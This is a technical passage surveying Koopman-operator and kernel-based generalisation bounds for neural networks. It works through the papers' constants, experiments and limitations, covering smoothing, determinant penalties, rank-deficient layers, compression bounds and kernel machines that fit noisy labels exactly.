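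$$\mathrm{SP}=\prod_l\frac{\|W_l\|^{s_l}}{\det(I+W_l^\top W_l)^{1/4}},\qquad \mathrm{BP}=\prod_l\frac{\|W_l\|}{\det(I+W_l^\top W_l)^{1/4}}.$$

The first is modelled on the Sobolev bound and the second on their bound for the Brownian kernel. They call both proxies and state that neither is an evaluation of their theorems. Adding the identity keeps the determinant away from zero when a matrix is singular, but it also changes the scale. When both weight matrices have orthonormal columns, each proxy equals $2^{-3/2}\approx0.35$, although the theorem's weight factors are 1.

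BP was smaller than SP in the experiment and varied less between runs. The formulas make this almost inevitable, because they have the same denominators and SP raises the norms to the powers 1.55 and 3.05 where BP uses the power 1, so BP is smaller whenever both norms exceed 1. Mohammadigohari and colleagues present the comparison as a description of the two proxies, not as evidence that one theorem is better.

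On MNIST they trained the earlier study's architecture from five starting points for 1,800 epochs, again with 1,000 training images. They added the sum of the first two layers' proxy factors to the loss, with a weight of 0.01. Average test accuracy was higher with the Brownian-style penalty than with no penalty, and lower with the Sobolev-style penalty. The earlier study had found that a penalty motivated by the Sobolev bound improved accuracy on the same task, so the benefit depends on the exact form of the penalty.

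The Sobolev-style penalty might hurt because it has no effect at first and then stops the norm from growing, which could prevent the network from learning useful directions. The first two layers start out with perpendicular unit columns. The second layer has 1,024 inputs and 2,048 outputs, and if its other singular values stay near 1, its penalty is about $\|W\|^{1024}/2^{256}$, where the denominator, about $10^{77}$, comes from the determinant term. This is about $10^{-15}$ when the largest singular value is 1.15 and about $10^{11}$ when it is 1.22.

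The Brownian-style result is harder to explain, because at the same starting point that penalty is about $10^{-59}$ for the first layer and even smaller for the second. It stays negligible unless nearly all the singular values collapse, so as written it can't have affected training. The higher accuracy may be due to random variation between runs or implementation details, and comparing all three versions from identical starting weights would help distinguish these explanations.

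## The square-integrable version for tanh, sigmoid and Leaky ReLU

The Sobolev theorem excludes tanh, the sigmoid and the plain Leaky ReLU because it requires many bounded derivatives and an inverse that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. *Why High-Rank Neural Networks Generalize?* (Hashimoto, Sonoda and colleagues, 2026) removes both conditions by working in $L^2$, the space of square-integrable functions. The squared norm there is $\int |f|^2$, which involves no derivatives, so the kink in the Leaky ReLU is not a problem. The integral can also run over a bounded region, on which the inverse of tanh is well behaved.

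The effect of an invertible weight matrix becomes simpler too. Substituting $y=Wx$ gives

$$\|h\circ W\|^2=\int|h(Wx)|^2dx=\frac{\|h\|^2}{|\det W|}.$$

The layer therefore contributes a factor of $1/|\det W|^{1/2}$, without the power of $\|W\|$ that the Sobolev factor has in its numerator. For $W=2I$ in 100 dimensions, the new factor is $2^{-50}$, or about $10^{-15}$, while the Sobolev factor is never below 1.

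### Smoothing the network

As the first section noted, $L^2$ is not an RKHS. It treats two functions that differ only at one point as the same function, because their integrals agree. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026), which builds function spaces for deep networks, notes that the pointwise behaviour of limits in such spaces is therefore not well defined. Training loss, however, depends on the function's values at the training points.

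Hashimoto and colleagues replace each value with a local average. For a network $f$ with $d$ inputs, the smoothed network is

$$f_c(x)=\int f(y)\,p_x(y)\,dy,\qquad p_x(y)=\Big(\frac c\pi\Big)^{d/2}e^{-c\|y-x\|^2}.$$

Here $p_x$ is a normal density centred at $x$, with standard deviation $\tau=1/\sqrt{2c}$ in each coordinate, which we call the smoothing width. As $c$ grows, the density narrows and $f_c(x)$ approaches $f(x)$ if $f$ is continuous at $x$. The average $f_c(x)$ is the inner product $\langle f,p_x\rangle$ in $L^2$, so it is finite for every square-integrable $f$.

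### A kernel on the parameters

Let $\theta$ stand for all the weights and biases, and $f_\theta$ for the network they define. Hashimoto and colleagues define a kernel on parameters instead of inputs:

$$k(\theta,\theta')=\langle f_\theta,f_{\theta'}\rangle.$$

Its RKHS consists of functions of $\theta$. For a fixed input $x$, the smoothed output $F_x(\theta)=\langle f_\theta,p_x\rangle$ is such a function. If linear combinations of networks can approximate $p_x$ in $L^2$, then $F_x$ has the same norm in the RKHS as $p_x$ has in $L^2$. The reproducing property says that $F_x(\theta)=\langle F_x,k(\cdot,\theta)\rangle$, so

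$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n\le\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\varepsilon\sup_\theta\Big\langle k(\cdot,\theta),\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_iF_{x_i}\Big\rangle\le\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,\sup_\theta\|f_\theta\|\,\max_i\|p_{x_i}\|.$$

The length of $k(\cdot,\theta)$ is $\sqrt{k(\theta,\theta)}=\|f_\theta\|$, and the random signs reduce the length of the sum to order $\sqrt n$, as in the ball bound.

The kernel on parameters is not essential to this result. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz directly to $\langle f_\theta,\sum_i\varepsilon_ip_{x_i}\rangle$ gives the same inequality and does not require linear combinations of networks to approximate $p_x$. There is also an ordinary kernel on the inputs behind it:

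$$\langle p_x,p_y\rangle=\Big(\frac{c}{2\pi}\Big)^{d/2}e^{-c\|x-y\|^2/2}.$$

This is the Gaussian kernel. If every $f_\theta$ has $L^2$ norm at most $R$, the smoothed networks lie in the ball of radius $R$ in the kernel's RKHS. The theorem is therefore the ball bound for a Gaussian kernel, with $R$ estimated layer by layer.

For networks of constant width, Hashimoto and colleagues get that estimate from group representations, which turn the elements of a group into linear operators so that combining two elements multiplies their operators. Here the group consists of the invertible affine maps, and the operator for weights $W$ and shift $b$ is

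$$\rho(W,b)h(x)=|\det W|^{1/2}\,h(W(x-b)).$$

The factor in front offsets the change in volume, so $\rho$ preserves norms. Alternating these operators with activation operators $K_\sigma$ and applying the result to the output function $g$ gives a scaled network. Its norm is at most $\|g\|\prod\|K_{\sigma_l}\|$ for any weights. The real network is the scaled one divided by $\prod|\det W_l|^{1/2}$, so the determinants appear in the denominator of its norm bound.

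Using a different group gives a different architecture. With the Heisenberg group, a layer shifts its input and multiplies its output by a complex wave. Neither step changes the norm, so the bound for this architecture has no weight factor.

### The theorem for injective weights

For layers that widen, Hashimoto and colleagues choose a region $X_{l}$ that contains the outputs of layer $l$ (with $X_0$ for the inputs) and a region $\tilde X_l$ that contains the values entering its activation. Each region has its own $L^2$ space. The image $W_lX_{l-1}$ is a thin slice of $\tilde X_l$, just as a line is a slice of the plane. The substitution now gives $\det(W_l^*W_l)^{-1/2}$ times the integral of $|h|^2$ over the slice. To compare this with the integral over the whole region, they define

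$$\alpha_l(h)=\left(\frac{\int_{W_lX_{l-1}}|h|^2}{\int_{\tilde X_l}|h|^2}\right)^{1/2}.$$

The bound for the smoothed networks is then

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n\le\frac{\|p\|\,\|g\|}{\sqrt n}\;\sup_{W_1,\dots,W_L}\;\prod_{l=1}^{L}\frac{\alpha_l(f_l)}{\det(W_l^*W_l)^{1/4}}\;\prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\|K_{\sigma_l}\|,$$

where $\|p\|$ is the norm of the smoothing density and $f_l$ is the function that the network above $W_l$ computes. (Hashimoto and colleagues print the product of the $\alpha_l$ only up to $L-1$, but their proof gives one for every weight matrix.) Biases again cost nothing.

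No constant bounds the ratio $\alpha_l$ for all square-integrable functions, because the slice has zero volume. Using the ratio here is legitimate because it stays inside the supremum, but the resulting bound is useful only if some limit on $\alpha_l$ holds for every network in the class. For $h(x)=e^{-\|x\|^2}$ on the plane, restricted to a line through the origin, $\alpha$ is 0.89, and for the narrower $e^{-100\|x\|^2}$ it is 2.8.

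Hashimoto and colleagues suggest enlarging $\tilde X_l$ until $\alpha_l\le1$, assuming that $|f_l|^2$ stays between two positive constants, but this reduces $\alpha_l$ only by increasing a later factor. The product of $\alpha_l$ and the norm of $f_l$ over the region is the norm over the slice, which does not depend on the region. For functions that decay, the lower constant also shrinks as the region grows. In the narrow Gaussian example, $\alpha$ is 2.8 even when the region is the entire plane.

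### What the activations cost

For an activation that acts on each neuron separately, the substitution $y=\sigma(x)$ gives

$$\|K_\sigma\|\le\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{d}\sup\frac{1}{\sigma'(x_i)}\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $d$ is now the width of the layer and the supremum runs over the values that reach the activation. Flat parts are therefore expensive.

For a Leaky ReLU with slope $a$ on the negative side, the estimate becomes $\max(1,a^{-d})^{1/2}$. This is exact, because a function that is nonzero only where all its inputs are negative reaches it. The smallest slope of tanh on $[-r,r]$ is $1/\cosh^2r$, so its factor is at most $\cosh(r)^d$. The table gives the limits for a layer of 100 neurons.

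| Activation | Range of its inputs | Limit on $\Vert K_\sigma\Vert$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.5 | any | $10^{15}$ |
| Leaky ReLU, slope 0.1 | any | $10^{50}$ |
| Tanh | $[-0.1,\,0.1]$ | 1.6 |
| Tanh | $[-1,\,1]$ | $10^{19}$ |
| Tanh | $[-3,\,3]$ | $10^{100}$ |
| Sigmoid | $[-1,\,1]$ | $10^{35}$ |

Tanh barely increases the bound while its inputs stay near zero, where it is nearly linear. The sigmoid has a slope of at most $\tfrac14$, which accounts for a factor of $10^{30}$ in its $10^{35}$. Weights four times as large in the next layer would cancel that factor. The ReLU remains excluded because its slope is zero for negative inputs, and Hashimoto and colleagues leave it to future work.

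In this bound, unlike the Sobolev one, large weights can cancel the activation factors. With a Leaky ReLU of slope 0.1 and $W=10I$, the determinant contributes $10^{-50}$ and the activation $10^{50}$. But Hashimoto and colleagues point out that a larger determinant can also increase other factors in the bound. With tanh or the sigmoid, it spreads the inputs further into the flat parts of the activation and raises $\|K_\sigma\|$. With unbounded activations such as the Leaky ReLU, it enlarges the region that reaches the output function and can raise $\|g\|$.

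For tanh with inputs in $[-1,1]^d$ and $W=wI$, the weight and activation factors multiply to $(\cosh w/\sqrt w)^d$. This product is smallest at $w\approx0.77$, where it equals $1.49^d$, or about $10^{17}$ for $d=100$. The theorem's class limits only determinants, so with tanh it also has to limit the size of the weights, because otherwise the activation factor is unbounded. For the Leaky ReLU, if $g$ is constant and $W$ is a multiple of the identity, the increase in $\|g\|$ exactly cancels the gain from the determinant.

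Multiplying the layer factors can also give a much worse estimate than bounding the function's norm directly. Suppose $g=1$ everywhere, $W=I$ and the activation is tanh, again on $[-1,1]^{100}$. The network's output is 1 everywhere, so its norm is the square root of the volume, $2^{50}\approx10^{15}$. The product of $\|K_\sigma\|$ and $\|g\|$ is about $10^{28}$. On the unit cube $[0,1]^d$, any network with values between $-1$ and 1 has norm at most 1, regardless of its weights, so the layer factors improve on this bound only if their product is below 1.

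### The price of smoothing

This leaves $\|p\|$, which takes one integral:

$$\|p\|^2=\Big(\frac c\pi\Big)^d\int e^{-2c\|y\|^2}dy=\Big(\frac c\pi\Big)^d\Big(\frac{\pi}{2c}\Big)^{d/2}=\Big(\frac{c}{2\pi}\Big)^{d/2}.$$

The norm is therefore $(c/2\pi)^{d/4}$, or $(2\sqrt\pi\,\tau)^{-d/2}$ in terms of the smoothing width. Hashimoto and colleagues give $(2c/\pi)^{d/2}$ for both the squared norm and the norm itself. When the smoothing is narrow enough that $c$ is above $\pi/8$, this constant is too large, so the theorem is still true but weaker than it needs to be.

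At $\tau=0.1$, $c=50$, and with 100 inputs the norm is $7.96^{25}\approx3\times10^{22}$. The printed constant would be about $10^{75}$. Even if every other factor is 1, reducing twice the complexity to 0.1 takes about $4\times10^{47}$ examples. With three inputs, the same smoothing contributes a factor of only 4.7.

Wider smoothing lowers the norm of $p$, which is 1 in every dimension at $\tau=1/(2\sqrt\pi)\approx0.28$. On the unit cube, the complexity is then at most $1/\sqrt n$ for all functions with values between $-1$ and 1, including those that fit random labels, because the averaging removes that fit. In 100 dimensions, smoothing averages over points at a typical distance of 2.8 from the input, while two random points in the cube are about 4.1 apart.

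Smoothing must be narrow to keep the smoothed network close to the original. If $f$ changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, smoothing can change its output by up to about $\tau\sqrt d$. Guaranteeing a change of at most 0.1 on images with 784 pixels requires $\tau\approx0.0036$, which makes the norm about $10^{744}$.

A bounded input region creates another problem, because the integral sets the function to zero outside it. If the region is $[0,1]^{784}$ and a pixel is exactly 0, half of the smoothing density in that direction falls outside the region. An image with 600 black pixels therefore has its output multiplied by at most $2^{-600}$, however narrow the smoothing. A larger region avoids this but increases the volume.

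### Why a large determinant lowers the bound

Take one input, $g(x)=e^{-x^2}$ and a single weight of 100. The network computes $e^{-(100x)^2}$, a spike of height 1 and width of about 0.01. Its $L^2$ norm is 0.11, a tenth of the norm of $g$, exactly as the factor $1/\sqrt{100}$ predicts. Smoothing at width 0.1 flattens the spike to a height of

$$\sqrt{\frac{50}{10{,}000+50}}\approx0.07.$$

A large determinant makes functions narrow spikes, which smoothing then nearly flattens. The bound is correct for the smoothed network, whose output hardly varies, but the original network still outputs 1 at the centre of the spike.

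The formula is false for the unsmoothed network. Suppose the weight is 1,000, any bias is allowed, and the 100 training inputs are at least 0.01 apart. For almost any pattern of random signs, the network can put its spike on an input with a positive sign, so its Rademacher complexity is about $1/100$. This is larger than the 0.006 that the theorem gives with smoothing at width 0.1. Any guarantee for the unsmoothed network therefore needs an extra term for the difference between the two networks, and this term can grow with the same weights that reduce the bound.

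### Experiments with penalties

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the theory in three experiments, each with three runs. All of them trained ordinary networks without smoothing.

The first repeated the synthetic task from the Sobolev paper with the same target and layer sizes, but with tanh and with the 1,000 training points drawn uniformly from $[-1,1]^3$. The network ended with $w_3e^{-\|x\|^2}$, where $w_3$ is a trainable number. Hashimoto and colleagues plotted the generalisation gap during training against

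$$r=|w_3|\;\sup\prod_{i=1}^3\frac{1}{1-x_i^2}\;\prod_{l=1}^{2}\det(W_l^*W_l)^{-1/4},$$

where the supremum is over the outputs of the tanh layer. The gap shrank as $r$ did. As in the Sobolev experiment, however, the training loss included a penalty on the plotted quantity (here $0.1r$), so the agreement is weak evidence. The plotted $r$ also omits the square root that the theorem applies to the activation term.

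Suppose that in this small network $W_1$ is the identity, $W_2$ has perpendicular unit columns, the biases are zero and $w_3=1$. The activation contributes a factor of 3.7, the output function 1.4 and smoothing at width 0.1 a further 4.7, so the complexity is at most $24.4/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.77$. For squared error between numbers in $[0,1]$, this bounds the generalisation gap by about 3.2. The gap cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous even with three inputs.

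The second experiment used 1,000 MNIST training images and the fully connected network of the 2023 paper, with a smoothed Leaky ReLU. Hashimoto and colleagues treated the top two layers as part of the output function, so the theorem needed only the first two weight matrices to be injective. They added 0.01 times the sum of three penalties:

- the largest slope of the inverse activation in each of the two lower layers;
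- $1/(1+\det(W_l^*W_l)^{1/4})$ for the same layers;
- the spectral norms $\|W_1\|+\|W_2\|$, in place of $\|g\|$.

Test accuracy was higher than with a penalty based on the Sobolev bound, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of the determinant. The first two matrices start with perpendicular unit columns, so their determinant penalties start at $\tfrac12$. Raising all 784 singular values of the first matrix by 1% cuts its penalty to 0.02, and lowering them by 1% raises it to 0.98. Outside this narrow range the penalty is nearly flat and hardly affects training. The remaining terms favour small spectral norms, as the penalty in the 2023 paper did.

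The estimate of the region is also too small. Hashimoto and colleagues assume that the values entering the first activation are at most $\|W_1\|+\|b_1\|_\infty$ in size, where $\|b_1\|_\infty$ is the largest bias. But $\|W_1\|$ limits how much the matrix stretches an input, and an image with 784 pixels between 0 and 1 can have length 28, so the values can be up to 28 times $\|W_1\|$ before adding the bias.

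The third experiment trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on the same images with tanh activations and a softmax output. The Sobolev theorem covers neither tanh nor softmax. The penalty discouraged saturated activations, a small minimum singular value and a large final weight matrix. Test accuracy was higher with the penalty, but any of its three terms could have caused the improvement, since they were used together. The minimum singular value is also only a stand-in for the determinant.

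### Networks trained on differential equations

In May 2026, *Unified generalization analysis for physics informed neural networks* extended the method to networks that learn to solve differential equations. Such a network $u_\theta$ takes a position as input and outputs, for example, the velocity of a fluid there. Training minimises how much the network violates the equation at chosen points, so the loss depends on the derivatives of $u_\theta$.

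The extension to a differential operator $\mathcal D$ uses the same averaging. It replaces $\mathcal D(u_\theta)(x)$ with $\langle p_x,\mathcal D(u_\theta)\rangle$, where $p_x$ is a smooth bump that vanishes at the boundary. If $\mathcal D$ is linear, integration by parts moves the derivatives from the network to the bump. The complexity is then at most $F\sup_\theta\|u_\theta\|/\sqrt n$, where $F$ bounds the norm of the differentiated bump. The $L^2$ theorem bounds $\|u_\theta\|$ by $P$.

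For nonlinear equations, the method uses a Taylor expansion. A product such as $u(s)u(t)$ is quadratic in $u$, but an operator can act linearly on it as a function of two points. If the expansion has order $r$, one version of the bound is

$$\frac{F}{\sqrt n}\,\big(1+P^2+P^4+\dots+P^{2r}+P^{2r}\big)^{1/2}.$$

With $P=10$ and $r=3$, the factor multiplying $F/\sqrt n$ is about 1,400, compared with 10 for a linear equation. The equation's nonlinearity therefore enlarges the bound exponentially.

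The nonlinear case has a gap, because recovering $u(x)^2$ from $u(s)u(t)$ requires setting $s=t$, which again restricts a function to a slice of zero volume. In one dimension, a spike of height $H$ and width $1/H^2$ has an $L^2$ norm of about 1, but the integral of its cube is about $H$, so no finite $F$ can cover cubic terms using the $L^2$ norm alone. The paper also bounds the Sobolev norm of the networks, which could close the gap, but that bound does not appear in the formula.

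One experiment used tanh layers of 64 neurons and 100 training points to solve the Navier–Stokes equations for a fluid in a square box whose top edge moves. A penalty based on the bound lowered the test loss for both the averaged equation and the ordinary pointwise one. The bumps had $c=0.1$, which by the printed formula gives them a radius of 10 on a square of side 1. Each would then be almost constant across the square and not vanish at its boundary, so the value of $c$ may be a misprint.

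The penalty for a layer was $0.01\,\tilde A/\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the geometric mean of the singular values and $\tilde A=1/(1+1/A)$ is a capped version of the squared activation factor $A$. For 64 tanh neurons with inputs in $[-1,1]$, $A$ is about $10^{24}$, so $\tilde A$ is 1 to within rounding error. In practice the penalty discouraged only small singular values.

A second experiment used the Monge–Ampère equation, which contains the logarithm of a determinant of second derivatives. The correlation between the test error and $(\tilde A/\sqrt D)^r$ was 0.879 for $r=1$, 0.884 for $r=2$ and 0.888 for $r=3$. The paper attributes the increase to the strong nonlinearity of the equation, but the differences are very small and the correlation was already high for $r=1$. The paper also notes that its bound does not account for the learning algorithm, and leaves bounds that do to future work.

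## Layers that discard information

Both Koopman theorems require injective weight matrices, and *Unified generalization analysis for physics informed neural networks* also requires determinants bounded away from zero. If $W$ is not injective, its null space contains a nonzero vector $v$. Then $W(x+tv)=Wx$ for every real number $t$, so $h\circ W$ is constant along every line in the direction of $v$. Wherever that constant is nonzero, its square has an infinite integral along the line, so $h\circ W$ lies outside the Sobolev space and the Koopman operator of $W$ has no finite norm.

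For example, if $h(y)=e^{-\|y\|^2}$ on the plane and $W=\operatorname{diag}(1,0)$, then $f(x)=e^{-x_1^2}$. If we replace the zero in $W$ with a small $\epsilon>0$, the integral of the squared function is $\pi/(2\epsilon)$, which goes to infinity as $\epsilon$ goes to zero.

By other measures $f$ is a simple function. The slope of $e^{-t^2}$ is never steeper than 0.86, so the contraction principle bounds the complexity of all functions $e^{-(w\cdot x)^2}$ with $\|w\|\le1$ by $0.86\,r/\sqrt n$ in any dimension, where $r$ is the length of the longest input. A kernel that depends only on the first coordinate, $\tfrac12e^{-|x_1-y_1|}$, also gives a finite bound. The norm of $f$ in its RKHS is 1.58, and the bound for the ball of that radius is $1.12/\sqrt n$. But that kernel works only for functions that don't depend on $x_2$. Training determines a layer's null space, so one function space has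 to cover every possible null space.

### Which layers are affected

Any layer with fewer outputs than inputs has a null space. The last layer of the MNIST network in the Koopman experiments, for example, discards at least 2,038 of its 2,048 input directions. Average pooling also discards directions by design, because it replaces each small block of pixels with its mean. Pooling a 28-by-28 image over 2-by-2 blocks keeps 196 of the 784 directions and discards the other 588.

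The exact ReLU discards information whatever the weights are. It sends every negative input to 0, so $h\circ\mathrm{ReLU}$ equals $h(0)$ on the negative half-line. Even when the inputs are limited to a bounded region, composition with the ReLU can increase the $L^2$ norm by an arbitrarily large factor, because a spike $h$ of tiny norm can have $h(0)=1$, and $h\circ\mathrm{ReLU}$ then equals 1 at every negative input. In a Sobolev space the ReLU's kink is a further obstacle, because a function with a kink has square-integrable derivatives only of orders below $3/2$, and a Sobolev RKHS for three or more neurons needs an order above $3/2$.

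### Carrying the discarded part along

In their 2023 paper, Hashimoto and colleagues propose two repairs for weight matrices with a null space. The first starts from the graph of the matrix, the set of pairs of an input and its output. Let $P$ be the projection onto the null space of $W$, and replace $W$ by

$$\tilde W x=(Wx,\,Px).$$

This map is injective. If $x$ and $y$ have the same image, then $W(x-y)=0$, so $x-y$ lies in the null space and equals $P(x-y)$, which is also zero. Each later layer passes on the coordinates that earlier layers discarded and adds those it would discard itself. At the end, the new network multiplies the original output by a cut-off function $\psi$ of all the carried coordinates. The cut-off equals 1 on a large region and falls to zero outside it, so the new network has the decay that $f$ lacked.

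The resulting bound has the same form as the injective one, with $\det(W^*W+I)^{1/4}$ in the denominator. This determinant is never below 1, so the bound stays finite for singular matrices. However, the printed formula is for the map $x\mapsto(Wx,x)$, which carries the whole input along, while the map above gives $\tilde W^*\tilde W = W^*W+P$. Both maps are injective, so either one gives a valid bound, but the two bounds can differ a lot. For a projection that keeps 50 of 100 coordinates, the weight factor is 1 with $P$ and about 6,000 with $I$. Carrying the whole input along helps when singular values are small but not zero. For $\operatorname{diag}(1,\,0.01)$, the factor is 10 with $P$ and about 1.2 with $I$.

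Multiplying by the cut-off is harmless as long as it equals 1 on everything the data can produce. The Rademacher complexity depends only on the network's values at the training inputs, and there the modified and original networks agree. A bound for one is then a bound for the other. This does require a limit on the biases, which cost nothing in the injective theorems, because from the second layer on a large bias can push a layer's output out of the region where $\psi=1$. (Alternatively, the cut-off can move with the bias.)

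The cost reappears in the norm of the final function, which now includes $\psi$. Hashimoto and colleagues note that this norm grows with the volume of the region, and also when $\psi$ falls steeply at the edge. A short calculation shows the least it can be. Take an excess smoothness of $\tfrac12$, for which the Sobolev kernel is $k(x,y)=B^2e^{-\|x-y\|}$, and let $X$ and $Y$ be independent random points of the region. The reproducing property and Cauchy–Schwarz give

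$$1=\mathbb E\,\psi(X)\le\|\psi\|\sqrt{\mathbb E\,k(X,Y)}\quad\Rightarrow\quad B\|\psi\|\ge\big(\mathbb E\,e^{-\|X-Y\|}\big)^{-1/2}.$$

If the region contains the corners of a unit cube in $m$ null directions, two random corners are about $\sqrt{m/2}$ apart, so $B\|\psi\|$ is at least about $e^{0.35\sqrt m}$. This lower bound is 33 for 100 null directions and about 8 million for the 2,038 that the MNIST classifier discards. The number of examples needed grows as the square of this factor.

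### Weighting the operator

The second repair leaves the weight matrices alone and puts a cut-off into each layer. The weighted Koopman operator takes $h$ to $\psi(x)\,h(Wx)$, where $\psi$ depends only on the part of $x$ in the null space. The network changes in the same way as before, by a product of cut-offs that equal 1 on the data. The layer's factor becomes

$$\frac{\|\psi\|\;G\;\max(1,\|W\|^{s})}{|\det W_r|^{1/2}},$$

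where $W_r$ is $W$ restricted to the directions perpendicular to its null space, so that $|\det W_r|$ is the product of the nonzero singular values, and $G$ is a restriction factor like the one for widening layers. Hashimoto and colleagues add that the same device admits tanh and the sigmoid to the Sobolev setting.

Here each layer contributes a factor of $\|\psi\|$ to the bound. Hashimoto and colleagues show that $G$ can cancel this factor, for instance when $\psi$ and the function computed by the layers above are both Gaussian. But $G$ has the norm of that function in its denominator, and the same norm appears later in the bound as a factor. The two norms cancel, leaving $\|\psi\|$ times the norm of the restricted function, however large $\|\psi\|$ is.

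This bound also jumps when a singular value reaches zero. A singular value of $10^{-6}$ contributes a factor of 1,000, but a singular value of exactly zero contributes only the cut-off. Two matrices that no practical test could tell apart can therefore have very different bounds.

### The volume version

The 2026 theory of Hashimoto and colleagues uses the weighted operator in $L^2$. The cut-off is now 1 on a box that contains the layer's possible inputs and 0 outside. The sharp edge adds nothing to the cut-off's $L^2$ norm, which is the square root of the box's volume in the null directions. On the unit square, for example, $e^{-x_1^2}$ has an $L^2$ norm of 0.77.

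The theorem as printed contains the volume, but its proof gives only the square root, which is correct. To see this, suppose a layer's activation is multiplied by $c$ and the next weight matrix is divided by $c$, so that the network computes the same function. The resulting changes in the activation factor, the determinant and the volume cancel if the bound uses the square root, but the full volume leaves a factor of $c^{m/2}$ for $m$ null directions, so a small enough $c$ would bring the bound as close to zero as we like. The printed bound is therefore larger than necessary when the volume exceeds 1, and wrong when it is below 1.

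Hashimoto and colleagues interpret the volume factor as a reason to discard noise, because the volume, and with it the bound, is small when the signal varies little in the null directions. But a small box lowers the norm of every bounded function on it, including those that use the narrow directions, so the theorem does not tighten the bound further for functions that ignore them.

The theorem still covers only the smoothed network, and smoothing acts on every input coordinate, including those the network ignores. Adding 100 irrelevant pixels therefore increases the smoothing penalty as much as adding 100 useful ones, even if the first layer discards the irrelevant ones.

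### Convolution and pooling

A convolutional layer slides one small filter over the whole image. Nicosia and Pardalos propose treating this layer as a large matrix and leave pooling to future work. Hashimoto and colleagues bound both convolution and pooling in the $L^2$ setting, for a single filter that wraps around the edges of the image and defines an invertible map. The eigenvalues of this map are the Fourier components of the filter, so the convolutional layer contributes a factor of one over the square root of their product to the bound.

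A filter that subtracts $a$ times the previous pixel from each pixel in a row of 28 has determinant $1-a^{28}$ on that row. The factor for the whole image is 1 to within rounding error for $a=0.5$, about $3.5\times10^8$ for $a=0.99$, and infinite for $a=1$. At $a=1$ the filter is a basic edge detector, which discards the overall brightness of each row, so theorists would have to treat it as a layer with a null space.

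The weighted operator handles pooling layers with a cut-off on the discarded directions. The cut-off does not change the network's values on the data, but the bound again grows with a volume, here that of the region the discarded directions range over. If the activation is bounded, as tanh is, this volume does not depend on the weights. With tanh and 2-by-2 pooling of a 28-by-28 image, each of the 588 discarded directions can range over a length of 4, and the square root of the volume is $2^{588}$, or about $10^{177}$.

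The proof also takes the determinant of the pooling matrix to be 1. But averaging over blocks of four has singular values of $\tfrac12$, which adds a further factor of $2^{98}$, or about $3\times10^{29}$. These constants make the bound vacuous. A pooling layer that comes first avoids the problem, since the pooled image can be treated as the input.

### What the stabilised determinant proves

Mohammadigohari and colleagues use $\det(I+W^*W)$ in their experiments, but they stress that the substitution alone does not prove that a rank-deficient layer has a bounded Koopman operator. They say a rigorous extension needs a different function space or a quotient space, which treats inputs that the layer maps to the same output as a single point. This seems to contradict the 2023 paper, which proves a bound containing the same determinant.

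Both statements are correct. Suppose a network has $L$ layers, each with $W=\operatorname{diag}(1,0)$ as before and the identity as activation. It computes $e^{-x_1^2}$ at every depth, but the stabilised factor $\|W\|^s/\det(I+W^*W)^{1/4}$ is 0.84 per layer, so the product is 0.03 after 20 layers. Because the product tends to zero with depth while the function stays the same, it cannot bound the function's complexity.

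The theorem of Hashimoto and colleagues avoids this because it takes both the determinant and the norm from the enlarged map, whose norm is larger. With that norm in the numerator, each layer's factor is at least 1.19 in this example, and the cut-off contributes its own norm. The guarantee needs the determinant, the larger norm and the cut-off's norm, so an experiment that uses only the determinant tests a regulariser, not the guarantee. Nicosia and Pardalos state that both repairs carry over to networks with several outputs, but they omit the proofs.

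### Bounds that reward low rank

Compression bounds treat discarded directions in the opposite way, since they shrink as the rank falls. They are small for any network that a much smaller one can closely imitate. Hashimoto and colleagues compare their work with two such bounds, one by Arora, Ge, Neyshabur and Zhang from 2018 and one by Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura from 2020. In the second, the main term is

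$$\sqrt{\frac Ln}\,\Big(\sum_{j=1}^L r_j\,(d_{j-1}+d_j)\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $r_j$ is the rank of the $j$-th matrix of the compressed network and $d_{j-1}$ and $d_j$ are its dimensions. The sum is roughly the number of values needed to write the matrices down. For one 2,048-by-2,048 matrix and 50,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the term is 0.9 at rank 10 and 13 at full rank.

The next table compares this count with the Sobolev factor, without any repair, for 100-by-100 matrices.

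| Matrix | Sobolev factor | Values to store |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 1 | 20,000 |
| Projection onto 10 coordinates | infinite | 2,000 |
| Half the singular values 1, half 0.5 | 34 million | 20,000 |

The first two rows show why Hashimoto and colleagues present the approaches as complementary, but the third is unfavourable for both. To support using each approach on different layers, they cite an experiment from the 2018 paper in which noise added to a network's signal died out quickly in the higher layers but hardly at all in the lower ones. Compression should therefore work well near the output, but the lower layers need another explanation. The Koopman bound could provide one only where those layers are also well conditioned, because a layer can preserve noise without having equal singular values.

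## Kernel machines that fit noisy labels exactly

The RKHS norm of a trained deep network is hard to compute, so the experiments on the Koopman bounds tracked stand-ins for it. The norm is easier to compute for a kernel machine, a model of the form $f=\sum_i c_i k(\cdot,x_i)$. If the model fits the labels $y$ exactly, its norm is $\sqrt{y^\top K^{-1}y}$, where $K$ has entries $k(x_i,x_j)$, as for the tangent kernel. Researchers can therefore measure the norm and test error of the same model and check whether the norm explains the error.

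Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, fitted kernel machines to the training labels of six real datasets (three of images, two of speech and one of newsgroup posts) and two synthetic ones. They used the Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}$, which is infinitely smooth, and the Laplacian kernel $e^{-\|x-y\|/\sigma}$, which has a kink where $x=y$. They trained some models by gradient descent until every training example was classified correctly, and fitted others by solving the linear system $Kc=y$ directly, which matches the labels to within rounding error.

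The models that fitted the training data exactly did well on new data, and stopping early gained little. On MNIST, the interpolating Gaussian kernel had a test error of 1.24%, and the best error at any recorded point of gradient descent was 1.21%. On greyscale CIFAR-10, the two figures were 51.56% and 50.74%.

### Noise raises the norm much more than the error

The old bounds allow a model with zero training error to generalise when the labels contain no noise, so good results on clean data pose little problem for the theory. Belkin and colleagues therefore added noise to the labels.

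Belkin and colleagues' first synthetic dataset has 50 coordinates. The first is normal with mean 0 for one class and mean 10 for the other, and the remaining 49 are uniform noise, so the classes hardly overlap. Making 1% of the labels noisy raised the norm more than tenfold, but the test error stayed at 1%, which they give as the best possible.

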